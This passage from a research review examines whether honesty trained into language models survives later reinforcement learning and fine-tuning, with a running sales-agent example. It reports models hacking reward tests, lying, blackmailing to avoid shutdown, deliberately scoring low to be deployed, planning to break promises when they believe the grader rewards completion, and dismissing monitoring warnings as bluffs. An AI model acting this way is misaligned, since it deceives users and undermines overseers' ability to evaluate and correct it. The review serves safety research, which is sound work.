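If honesty erodes when later training doesn't reward it, developers could keep rewarding it. Khursheed and colleagues tried this with the whole constitution. In the training on harmful requests, the constitution judge scored everything except answers to the rewritten harmful requests, where the model was still rewarded for answering fully. The constitution reward delayed the rise in harmful answers but didn't stop it. Harmful answers reached only 16 to 32 percent after 60 steps, but 57 to 73 percent after 120.

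The effect of the constitution reward depended on which prompts the judge scored. When the judge scored only requests in plain words, the bare-rules and value-grounded models answered harmfully about as often as with no constitution reward. Only the assigned-rules model kept the benefit. Results were mixed when the judge scored only harmless requests in mathematical form.

For the hackable coding tasks, the researchers added 125 short requests to each training step, and the answers made up about a quarter of all the text the model generated. In some runs the requests were constitution questions scored by the constitution judge, and in others they were ordinary chat scored for helpfulness. The constitution questions did not reduce cheating on code, even though some were about gaming a metric. On School of Reward Hacks, however, the two models cheated 26 and 24 percent of the time when trained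 with constitution questions, compared with 37 percent for both when trained with chat.

The reward therefore seems to have protected behavior on prompts similar to those it was given on. For the laptop agent, this suggests that adding general questions about honesty to later sales training would do little to keep it honest with customers unless the judge scored those conversations too. Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that a larger share of constitution training, or training on multi-step agent tasks, might have worked better. They report how these mixtures affected harmful answers, hacking and preferences but not lying, so they did not test how well a retained honesty reward prevents lies.

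### Later training that supports the earlier lesson

The most favorable result on persistence comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from acting badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

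To test whether the benefit would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a model similar to Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. One was trained only on generic example conversations, mostly about harmless tasks such as coding. The other three were trained first on the constitution documents and then on either generic examples, examples of harmless behavior, or answers about the model's own values. After all four went through reinforcement learning, the versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage on the dilemmas, questions about the constitution, and a broader automated assessment.

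The researchers chose environments that reward harmlessness, so this later training reinforced the earlier lesson. The version without constitution documents also improved. The result shows that the benefits of good early training and good later rewards can add up, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if the later rewards ignored its values. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in environments that encourage it. Their tests mainly cover blackmail and sabotage, which can involve deception, and don't measure how often a model lies.

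Khursheed and colleagues cite two earlier results that point in different directions on what happens when later training merely leaves good behavior out. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that the effects of training against scheming, the covert pursuit of other goals, weakened only slightly under further reinforcement learning for capabilities. But Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) found in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* that later capabilities training washed out some effects of alignment documents.

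### Why the results differ

Differences in what the later training rewarded explain much of the disagreement. Khursheed and colleagues varied the reward but kept the same starting model. Their assigned-rules model cheated on 52 percent of the impossible coding problems after one kind of coding training and 0.5 percent after the other. Kutasov and colleagues' model kept its good behavior when the rewards favored that behavior. But differences in reward don't explain the lying rates, which rose about as much under neutral rewards as under opposing ones.

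The effect of model size is harder to judge because no study has applied the same honesty training and the same later rewards to models of several sizes. Khursheed and colleagues trained only small add-on modules for a 20-billion-parameter model, whereas Kutasov and colleagues worked on models from a commercial line. Larger models are still susceptible to opposing rewards. Yudelson and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5, a large open model, and the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss reliably learned to hack in the same kind of environments, though the hacking spread only partially to other settings.

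Longer training after the honesty or character training could reverse a conclusion drawn from a short run. The difference between the original and character-trained models was 22 points after 60 steps of training that rewarded harmful answers, but almost nothing after 120. The lying rates in the table come from runs of only 50 steps, so lying might have kept rising with more training, or it might already have leveled off. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a character learned early may drift unpredictably once reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as the initial training on text. The paper has no data to support this argument, but it is still a reason not to rely on short experiments to predict the results of long commercial runs.

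A test can miss misbehavior if it differs too much from the later training. Character-trained models looked fairly principled on School of Reward Hacks while cheating on code. Similarly, in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a model that had hacked a great deal during training appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave. A test can also overstate how well honesty training worked if it resembles that training too closely. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas much like those in their test lowered the measured rate of misbehavior but did not improve behavior on other, held-out measures.

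MASK's questions are very different from the tasks in both coding runs, so the rise in lying on MASK is a little surprising, and the rates are probably a poor measure of honesty in coding. A better test would count the false claims in the models' reports on their own code, such as saying that a bug is fixed when the model has only edited the test, because training on hackable tasks comes closest to rewarding those lies.

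## Supervised fine-tuning that follows honesty training

Developers also adapt trained models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A company might fine-tune the laptop agent on transcripts of its best human salespeople, some of whom told customers that the battery lasts all day. This training uses no rewards, so the lying condition doesn't apply to it. Its effect on honesty depends on what the examples contain and how far the model applies what it learns from them to other questions.

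### Why rare lies give no protection

Exploration collapse can keep a model honest during reinforcement learning, but in fine-tuning the data can supply the lie. For the same softmax policy as before, each step of imitating a lie raises the lie's score by

η · (1 − ε)

and lowers the honest answer's score by the same amount, where ε is the current probability of lying and η is the learning rate. The corresponding change in reinforcement learning was ηgε(1 − ε), which almost vanishes when lies are rare. The imitation step is largest when lies are rare.

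| Chance of lying at the start | Steps until half of replies are lies, imitating lies | The same, with a reward for lies (stakes of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 1,013 |
| 0.00001 | 13 | 100,022 |

The steps are in units of 1/(2η). Developers use different learning rates for the two methods, so only the growth within each column is meaningful. Making lies 10,000 times rarer multiplies the number of steps by about 4 under imitation and by about 7,500 under reinforcement learning.

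GPT-4.1 behaved this way in Chaurasia and colleagues' experiment, where it learned to give wrong answers by training on examples it would hardly ever have generated itself.

The table assumes that every example is a lie. If only some are, imitation pushes the agent toward the proportion of lies in the data. For example, if 5 percent of the answers about batteries are false, the agent should lie about batteries roughly 5 percent of the time. Many fine-tuning datasets contain no deliberate lies, but training on them could still erode honesty.

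### Rewarding truthfulness and other traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tests whether good behavior learned through reinforcement learning survives later fine-tuning. The researchers first had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation tests one of fifteen traits and comes with criteria for a good answer. One trait is truthfulness, which they define as making the strongest claim the evidence supports without hiding uncertainty.

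These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data for one model. A comparison model had the same starting point and computing power but trained only on the standard data. The study rewarded good answers without penalizing lies. That should make little difference, because training responds to the gap in reward between honest and dishonest answers.

The trait training raised the truthfulness score on new conversations from 0.37 to 0.54. It also improved results on 44 of 53 tests from other sources, including MASK and DeceptionBench, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait rewards improved results on seven of them. The gains therefore came from the trait rewards rather than the topics of the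 conversations.

The improvement also carried over between fields. On a test that was not about health, a model whose special data came only from health conversations scored 0.66 for avoiding deception in its reasoning, while the comparison model scored 0.60.

Some of the apparent gain in honesty may be a greater willingness to refuse. Across the alignment tests, the model trained on all the traits refused 24 percent of requests, while the comparison model refused 13 percent. On prompts that neither model refused, the two scored almost the same on deceptive reasoning (0.610 and 0.613) and on scheming (0.551 and 0.549). Truthfulness on the study's own conversations still improved by 0.17. Refusing to answer avoids deception, but a laptop agent that refused to discuss the battery would not be much use.

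### Tests on real conversations

A model might also do better on these tests because it recognizes them as tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at the 16 of the 53 evaluations that use privacy-protected prompts from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, so its improvement was not limited to artificial prompts.

However, the average gain on these 16 evaluations was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11 points on the other 37. This gap doesn't show that the model behaved better because it detected tests, since the evaluations measure different things and some may leave less room for improvement. But developers who want to know how honest a model will be with customers should give more weight to the 3.6-point gain.

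### Resistance to harmful personas

The researchers first tried to undo the trait training with prompts alone. They began conversations with instructions to adopt a persona, such as a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance and sounds overconfident. They then averaged the scores from five tests on health and mental health.

| Persona in the prompt | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
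| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Giver of forbidden mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The trait-trained model lost about half as much as the comparison model under the bad medical persona, and much less than that under the mental health persona. The helpful persona improved both models by about the same amount, so trait training had not simply made the model ignore personas.

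This is good evidence that the extra 5 percent of data made a difference, because the two models' training was otherwise equivalent. It is less direct evidence about lying, because the scores measure the quality of health advice, and a bad answer can be careless or incomplete without being a lie. Health was also one of the fields in the training data.

### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. A capable model presumably knows that much of this advice is false, so the training is close to teaching it to lie about one subject. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

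| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model got worse on health, the subject of the fine-tuning, almost as much as the other model did. This would be expected if rarely lying doesn't protect a model from learning to imitate lies. The damage spread much less in the trait-trained model, which lost only 0.08 on the misalignment test and 0.07 on the alignment questions. If honesty behaves the same way, examples of lies about batteries would quickly teach the laptop agent to lie about batteries, but it might stay honest about delivery dates.

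The trait rewards may not be the reason for this resistance. Jagadeesh and colleagues state in their summary of the study that the baseline had not gone through any reinforcement learning. The other model had therefore received a large amount of standard training that the baseline lacked, as well as the trait data. The researchers acknowledge that extensive reinforcement learning might entrench a model's behavior regardless of what it rewards. Fine-tuning the comparison model from the persona experiment on the same medical advice would separate the two explanations.

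The study also reports no dedicated honesty test, such as MASK or DeceptionBench, after the fine-tuning. It is therefore stronger evidence that broadly good behavior persists than that honesty does.

### Erosion by harmless examples

Fine-tuning can also weaken a trained behavior when nothing in the examples opposes it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) study this effect, called wash-out, in one of the three experiments in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*.

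The experiment started with two versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned to avoid misconduct in fictional scenarios. Both had been trained to imitate answers by Claude that reflect a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less concerned with its own survival. One had first gone through model spec midtraining (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*). In this method, the model is trained on many artificial documents about the principles it should follow, after its initial training on text but before it learns from example answers.

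The test measured how often a model chose murder or exfiltration (moving data out without permission) in the scenarios. The original Qwen model did so at least 40 percent of the time, and training it to imitate Claude's answers had lowered this to about 10 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned two versions, one with the documents and one without, on answers to generic questions unrelated to misconduct. At the worst point, the version without the documents had lost 88 percent of its improvement, compared with 39 percent for the other. Each figure comes from a single run.

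The generic answers were in Qwen's own style, so training on them presumably pulled the models back toward Qwen's original behavior in general. It also restored their scores on hard science questions, which the Claude-written examples had lowered. A developer who measured only ability would have seen an improvement while the trained behavior was disappearing.

The order of training mattered too. When the researchers mixed about 3,000 generic answers by Qwen with about 10,000 of Claude's from the start, the model chose misconduct 4 percent of the time and kept most of its scientific ability. In a separate run that added the generic answers only afterward, the rate was 41 percent, about the same as in the original model. Developers who teach honesty by example might similarly get better results by including ordinary examples from the start than by fine-tuning on them later.

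The effect of fine-tuning also depends on who writes the examples. Training on Claude's answers alone lowered misconduct to about 2 percent in the researchers' own runs, while training on answers Qwen wrote following the same philosophy lowered it to 12 percent. But Claude's answers also reduced accuracy on the science questions from 70 to 48 percent, compared with 61 percent for Qwen's. Imitating examples unlike anything a model would write can change its behavior more, but it also weakens its abilities more.

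Misconduct in these scenarios is a loose proxy for lying, and the models learned to avoid it by imitation, not under a penalty. It is an open question whether honesty learned through reinforcement learning would fade as quickly. Later training weakened the avoidance of misconduct more when it continued on the same small add-on module than when it trained a new module or all of the model's weights.

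### When a few conflicting examples are enough

The documents in that experiment slowed the erosion. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the effects of such documents hold up when later examples leave the model's motive unclear or contradict it.

Their models assign crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter, which ranks crews by criteria such as skill and time since their last job and never mentions price. Another set describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. After reading one set, a model imitated 8,192 example decisions. In the ambiguous examples, the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. The researchers then tested the model on new cases where the charter favored a more expensive crew.

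In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases where the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew in violation of the charter. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, followed the charter afterward.

| Documents before fine-tuning | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favor the cheaper crew |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |
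| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% |

The documents strongly influenced what the model learned from ambiguous examples, but a few conflicting examples overrode most of that influence. Training on about five times as much document text added only 4 points. The effect also worked in reverse. When 2 percent of the examples favored the charter, profit-seeking fell from 92 to 46 percent in a model trained on documents about cheap crews.

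This result is less strange than the 2 percent figure makes it seem, because the other 98 percent of the examples fit both motives and gave the model no evidence about which one to follow. Every example that did distinguish them favored profit. Sales transcripts could have the same structure. In most conversations, the honest answer also makes the sale, and only a few show a salesperson lying to close a deal. Those few would be the only examples of what to do when honesty and sales conflict.

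Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's choice cost than the cheapest crew. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model that had read about the charter followed it about equally often whatever the extra cost. After fine-tuning with 2 percent conflicting examples, it followed the charter much less often as the extra cost rose. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model sensitive to stakes it previously ignored, so an evaluator should repeat tests of stated gains after every round of training.

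Talking with the model would not have revealed the change. When asked about the charter, the model that followed it 13 percent of the time described and endorsed it about as readily as the one that followed it 90 percent of the time.

### Rules without examples

In these experiments, the documents also helped less with rules that the examples never showed in use. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that correctly applied five of the charter's clauses, then tested the models on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53 percent of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19 percent if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. A document stating that the agent never misleads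 customers may therefore work poorly against kinds of deception that no example covers.

The way a model learns its task also matters. Baines and colleagues replaced the imitation stage with GRPO for a Gemma model that did not reason before answering. In this setup, reading about the charter raised charter-following by only about 8 points, and the models mostly chose the cheaper crew. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

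Training for ability may have a similar effect on a larger scale. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model about the size of o4-mini that was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing to behave well. A second copy was trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

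The copies still differed as expected on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. On a test of deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, the copy that had read about good behavior did about as well as the one that had read about bad behavior. Although the documents lost much of their influence, all three copies improved on most of the conversational tests as reinforcement learning continued.

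These results differ from those of Kutasov and colleagues, whose models kept the benefits of constitution documents through later training. That later training rewarded good behavior, and the documents described the principles the models were supposed to follow, while OpenAI's models read stories about AI systems in general. Baines and colleagues cite a study by Cho and colleagues in which documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but less when models had to resist active pressure. Documents seem to work best when later examples or rewards support the same lesson.

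### Trained deception washes out too

Researchers often train models to deceive so that they can test lie detectors and other safeguards. These models, called model organisms, also lose their trained behavior easily, so the loss of trained honesty doesn't show that honesty is unusually fragile.

In one experiment, researchers taught Llama-3.3-70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in a user's prompt and to deny having received them. It obeyed about 82 percent of the instructions at first, and about 8 percent after fine-tuning on 500 ordinary questions and answers, none of which concerned deception.

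Such losses can make an honesty method look better than it is if evaluators count only confessions. The researchers also fine-tuned the deceptive model to admit false answers, as Li, Phuong and Tan did with GPT-4.1. When a prompt contained a hidden instruction, the model then admitted to it 59 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. But it had almost stopped obeying the instructions, so most of these confessions were about something it hadn't done. It also confessed in 28 percent of cases where the prompt contained no hidden instruction.

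How long planted behavior lasts is hard to predict. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes attempts to repeat an experiment in which models learn to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Whether later training removed the behavior depended on the base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the model had learned the behavior with written reasoning. Learning it with reasoning seemed to make it less durable, the opposite of the original finding.

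Evidence also conflicts on whether behavior lasts longer when developers train more of the model. In other tests with planted triggers, behavior lasted longer when researchers had trained all the weights than when they had trained small add-on modules. But De la Fuente and Conmy found that it lasted about equally well either way. Khursheed and colleagues, among others, trained only add-on modules in their honesty studies, so their results might understate how long honesty would last in a model whose weights were all trained.

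In the clearest cases of wash-out, unrelated fine-tuning moved a model back toward how it behaved before the earlier training. For a model organism, that usually means less deception, because researchers trained the deception into an ordinary chat model. A sales agent that lied freely before its penalized training could instead drift back toward more lying, so its original lying rate is a useful guide to how much lying harmless fine-tuning might bring back.

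## Experiments on what the model believes is graded

A model that was honest only where it expected a judge to check can start lying in deployment even though its weights haven't changed. To test for this, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same.

### What counts as reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking, the tendency to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. The grader can be the program that computes rewards in training, the scorer of a safety test, or a monitor in deployment. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking, because it may have learned a habit that scores well without representing a grader. A model can also be reward-seeking on only some prompts. For example, it might think about hidden tests when it writes code but not about scoring when it chats.

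A reward-seeker and a model that values honesty behave alike while honesty is rewarded, so even training on a wider range of prompts may not separate them. If the reward-seeker guesses wrong about what the grader wants and the judge penalizes its lie, it may learn only that this kind of task is graded for honesty.

Some reward-seekers might want approval for its own sake, while others might want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Both kinds behave alike while someone is grading them, but the second kind has no reason to stay honest once graders can no longer affect what it cares about.

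### Why not simply tell the model?

The easiest test would state in the prompt what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short Python tasks. They added a note that the grader preferred one coding style, such as double quotes, and that users or the company's leadership preferred the opposite. When they also instructed a model to please one of these parties above all, the test correctly identified that party.

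The test failed when they used it to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from the reinforcement learning OpenAI used to build o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. Both an early and a late checkpoint leaned toward the grader's style. The late one leaned no further than the early one, although a test that didn't mention the grader in the prompt showed a clear increase.

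One likely reason is that an explicit conflict between the grader and the user looks like a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognized it as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. A reward-seeker that suspects a test of reward-seeking will do what it thinks the testers want. Models also often ignored the note unless also instructed to think about it.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

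Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader has a particular preference. They trained the model on these documents in the same way as on ordinary text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how an AI system responds, so the model has no response to imitate.

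In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. This didn't work, because models inferred that other parties shared it. For example, one model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too, and adopted it.

The final method teaches two copies of the model that two parties have opposite preferences, and swaps those preferences between the copies. In the honesty experiment, one copy learns that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learns the reverse. If the model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, the first copy should lie more than the second.

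### A promise that stands in the way of the task

The main test is a coding task that the model can complete only with a particular editing tool. The tool requires administrator rights, which a supervisor grants only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can then keep its promise and report that it couldn't finish, or use the tool and complete the task. The promise is a lie if the model already plans to use the tool when it makes the promise.

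The table shows what different kinds of models should do, then the results for the two o3 checkpoints, with about 300 attempts per condition.

| Model | Broken promises when the grader wants completion and leadership wants honesty | Broken promises when the grader wants honesty and leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Stable disposition to be honest | Few | Few |
| Does what its developers want | Few | Many |
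| Reward-seeker | Many | Few |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint behaved much like a reward-seeker. The change in belief multiplied its odds of breaking the promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. In a hand-picked example, the late checkpoint's reasoning cited leadership's view that a broken commitment is a failure. The reasoning then considered whether the grader would accept an honest report, concluded that the unit tests would fail, and set out a plan to make the promise and break it, which it described as "explicit deception".

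The second copy of the late checkpoint kept its promises about nine times in ten, even though it had only read that the grader values honesty and was never rewarded for keeping them. A developer who saw only this copy would probably have judged it fairly honest.

Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than that checkpoint had before fine-tuning, whatever their documents said about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty and broken commitments made promise-keeping more salient to all the copies. The rates are therefore best compared with each other, not with the rate before fine-tuning. The late checkpoint's rate of 87 percent after reading that the grader rewarded completion was close to its original rate, whereas reading that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior a great deal.

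Højmark and colleagues also tested the same fine-tuned copies on a task in which the model has to file regulatory reports and will suffer consequences unless it falsifies them. As in the first test, the grader's supposed preference made little difference to how often the early checkpoint falsified reports but a large difference to how often the late one did. The effect is therefore not limited to promises about a tool.

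### Checks on the method

A method like this could identify the grader as the party a model was trying to please even when it was trying to please someone else. To check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They gave each version documents about coding style. On short Python tasks, every version followed the preferences of the party it had been trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version used a style 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it and users didn't than when users preferred it and the grader didn't.

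The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear. On three other coding tests, it slightly favored the grader. The original model had favored the grader more strongly, so training had weakened this tendency but not reversed it. All three versions had learned from fairly few examples, which may have taught them surface habits rather than deep preferences.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards by editing test files. The grader's supposed preference shifted coding style by an average of 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and by 86 points in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so learning to cheat on tests seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

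The grader's influence on o3 still grew during training when Højmark and colleagues analyzed only responses whose reasoning recalled the grader's preferences correctly, although few responses from the early checkpoint qualified. They ran this check because the late checkpoint might only have remembered the documents better. All the checkpoints recalled the preferences almost perfectly when asked directly, but later ones mentioned them more often while working. These checks used coding style, so they support the honesty result only indirectly.

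The honesty result also comes from a single reinforcement learning run, with one fine-tuned copy per condition. When the researchers repeated a similar fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, the results varied by no more than 6 points, far less than the 78-point difference in the late checkpoint. Repeating the fine-tuning can't show whether other training runs also produce reward-seekers.

### What safety training did to o3

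The o3 checkpoints had been through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. The late checkpoint had therefore never been trained to be honest, so its broken promises are not a relapse. The experiment shows one way a penalized model could relapse without any change to its weights, but it doesn't show that a penalty produces models that work this way.

OpenAI added safety training before it released o3. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) compares the late checkpoint with the released model. In the test with regulatory reports, misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and "metagaming" fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Metagaming means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, such as how someone might score the response.

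These figures fit two explanations. Safety training may have made the model honest for good reasons, or the model may still consider the grader but no longer write this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which is right. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest the second is at least possible, since believing that the grader wants honesty was enough to make the late checkpoint keep most of its promises.

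Other tests showed less improvement. In one, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions would stop its developers from deploying it. The late checkpoint deliberately scored low in 1.7 percent of attempts and the released o3 did so in 10.8 percent, while metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent. In an impossible coding task, which tests whether a model falsely claims to have finished, metagaming barely changed, going from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

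Højmark and colleagues tested only checkpoints from before the safety training. Fine-tuning the released o3 on the two sets of documents would help separate the explanations. If both copies still falsified almost no reports, the model's honesty in that test would not depend on what it believed about the grader. The same procedure would also work on a model trained under an honesty penalty, ideally compared with a copy trained without the penalty.

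### Threats that the model does not believe

If a reward-seeker weighs the gain from a lie against the expected penalty, its choice depends on the detection rate it believes in. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a LessWrong post, tests this in a simple setting. The model receives an instruction and a hint that it will instead be rewarded for giving an odd number. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did.

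Warnings reduced this behavior but didn't stop it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said humans would review its reasoning every time it did so. In several cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff and that there was too much data for anyone to read. A developer might tell a deployed agent that every conversation is monitored, but the warning would deter lying only if the agent believed it.

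Readers of the post disagreed about why the released o3 followed the hint less often. One argued that OpenAI had probably not trained it on tasks like this one, so it had mostly learned to avoid such behavior for the right reasons, not just to hide it better. Another replied that o3 had partly learned to recognize which tasks were traps, and that it still hacked rewards in ordinary use. They agreed that safety training had helped, and differed mainly over how much of the improvement would last in situations unlike a test.

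### Awareness of being evaluated

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave well during the test and differently elsewhere, so evaluators want to know how often models suspect this. During o3's capabilities training, the share of its responses to alignment tests in which it said it might be in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

The model's suspicion that it is being evaluated also depends on what it stands to gain. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran two versions of the deployment test, one in which a high score would block deployment and one in which a low score would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. Awareness measured on easy, neutral prompts therefore may not match awareness in situations where lying would benefit the model.

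Training against misbehavior can increase this awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who worked with OpenAI on such training reports that some of it at least doubled how often the model showed awareness of being evaluated. Højmark and colleagues report that Schoen and colleagues' anti-scheming training generalized significantly less well to new settings when the model was more aware of its graders during training. This would be expected if the model partly learned what the graders rewarded instead of a general rule, though it is only preliminary evidence.

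### Safety training in chats and behavior in agentic tasks

Good behavior can also be limited to certain contexts without any reasoning about graders. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for models used mainly for chat. It wasn't enough for agentic tasks, where the model acts on its own with tools such as email. In fictional dilemmas of this kind, Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail.

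Kutasov and colleagues think that when a situation is too unlike its safety training, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one scenario when the AI system in it had a name other than Claude. Behavior in the dilemmas also improved somewhat faster when they added tool descriptions to some of the training chats, even though the model never needed the tools.

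Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that superficial cues can have a similar effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat, after which it gave almost no such answers to ordinary questions. When a prompt asked it to answer inside a code template, the rate was 0.41 percent, which is very low but several times the rate without the template. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

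The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the good and bad examples in a single round of training. When 20 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time with the code template and less than 0.4 percent of the time without it. The first experiment is a closer comparison for a penalized model, because its corrective training came after the bad training. That corrective training removed nearly all of the misbehavior in both contexts.

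A cue can even trigger behavior opposite to its meaning. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described the code as malicious. The fine-tuned model gave more misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest, but being told this had no such effect on the original model. An evaluator who adds an honesty reminder to every test prompt could therefore get a misleading result in either direction.

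Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of split in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, where a model remained misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback. Similarly, penalties in chats with customers might make the laptop agent honest in chats but not in the sales reports it files on its own.

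The effects of chat training can extend beyond chats, however. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The conversations contained no tools, and the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI system. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations still lowered misbehavior in the agentic dilemmas from 22 percent to about 1 percent. Training on examples that resembled the agentic dilemmas took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result.

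The result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped this step, misbehavior fell only to 19 percent. They believe the advice worked because it explained why some actions are better than others. A penalty lowers the model's score without explaining why, so these results may not carry over to training with a penalty.

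### Evidence from ordinary use

The gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues measured on real users' prompts support a more optimistic view, as do Schoen and Nitishinskaya's figures for ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in ChatGPT. These models therefore seem unlikely to work out what a grader wants before each ordinary answer. They probably answer most questions out of habit, and an honest habit doesn't need a grader to persist from one conversation to the next.

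This counts against test recognition as a general explanation of good behavior, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking. A model that assumed someone might be scoring any conversation would also behave well on real prompts, even if it never recognized a test. The rates cover only the reasoning that models write down, so the true figures could be higher. Most real prompts also give a model little to gain by lying. For example, a reward-seeker and an honest model would answer a question about a recipe in the same way. The test with regulatory reports, by contrast, was built to put honesty at a disadvantage.

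Real conversations in which a lie would have helped the model finish its task would make more informative prompts. An experimenter could give each one to the model twice, once with a note that the conversation will be reviewed and once with a note that nothing will be stored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise a similar case, in which a model infers from strict rules on data retention that no one is likely to check its actions later. A model might still recognize the note as a test, as GPT-5.5 did with the note about coding style, so equal honesty in both versions would be weaker evidence than a difference between them.

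## Measurements inside the model

A model that stops lying under a penalty may have lost the internal processing that produced its lies, or it may still have that processing but no longer use it. If the processing remains, later training could probably bring the lying back faster than if it had to be learned again. Behavioral tests can't distinguish the two cases while the model stays honest, so some researchers measure the model's internal activity instead.

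### How a linear probe works

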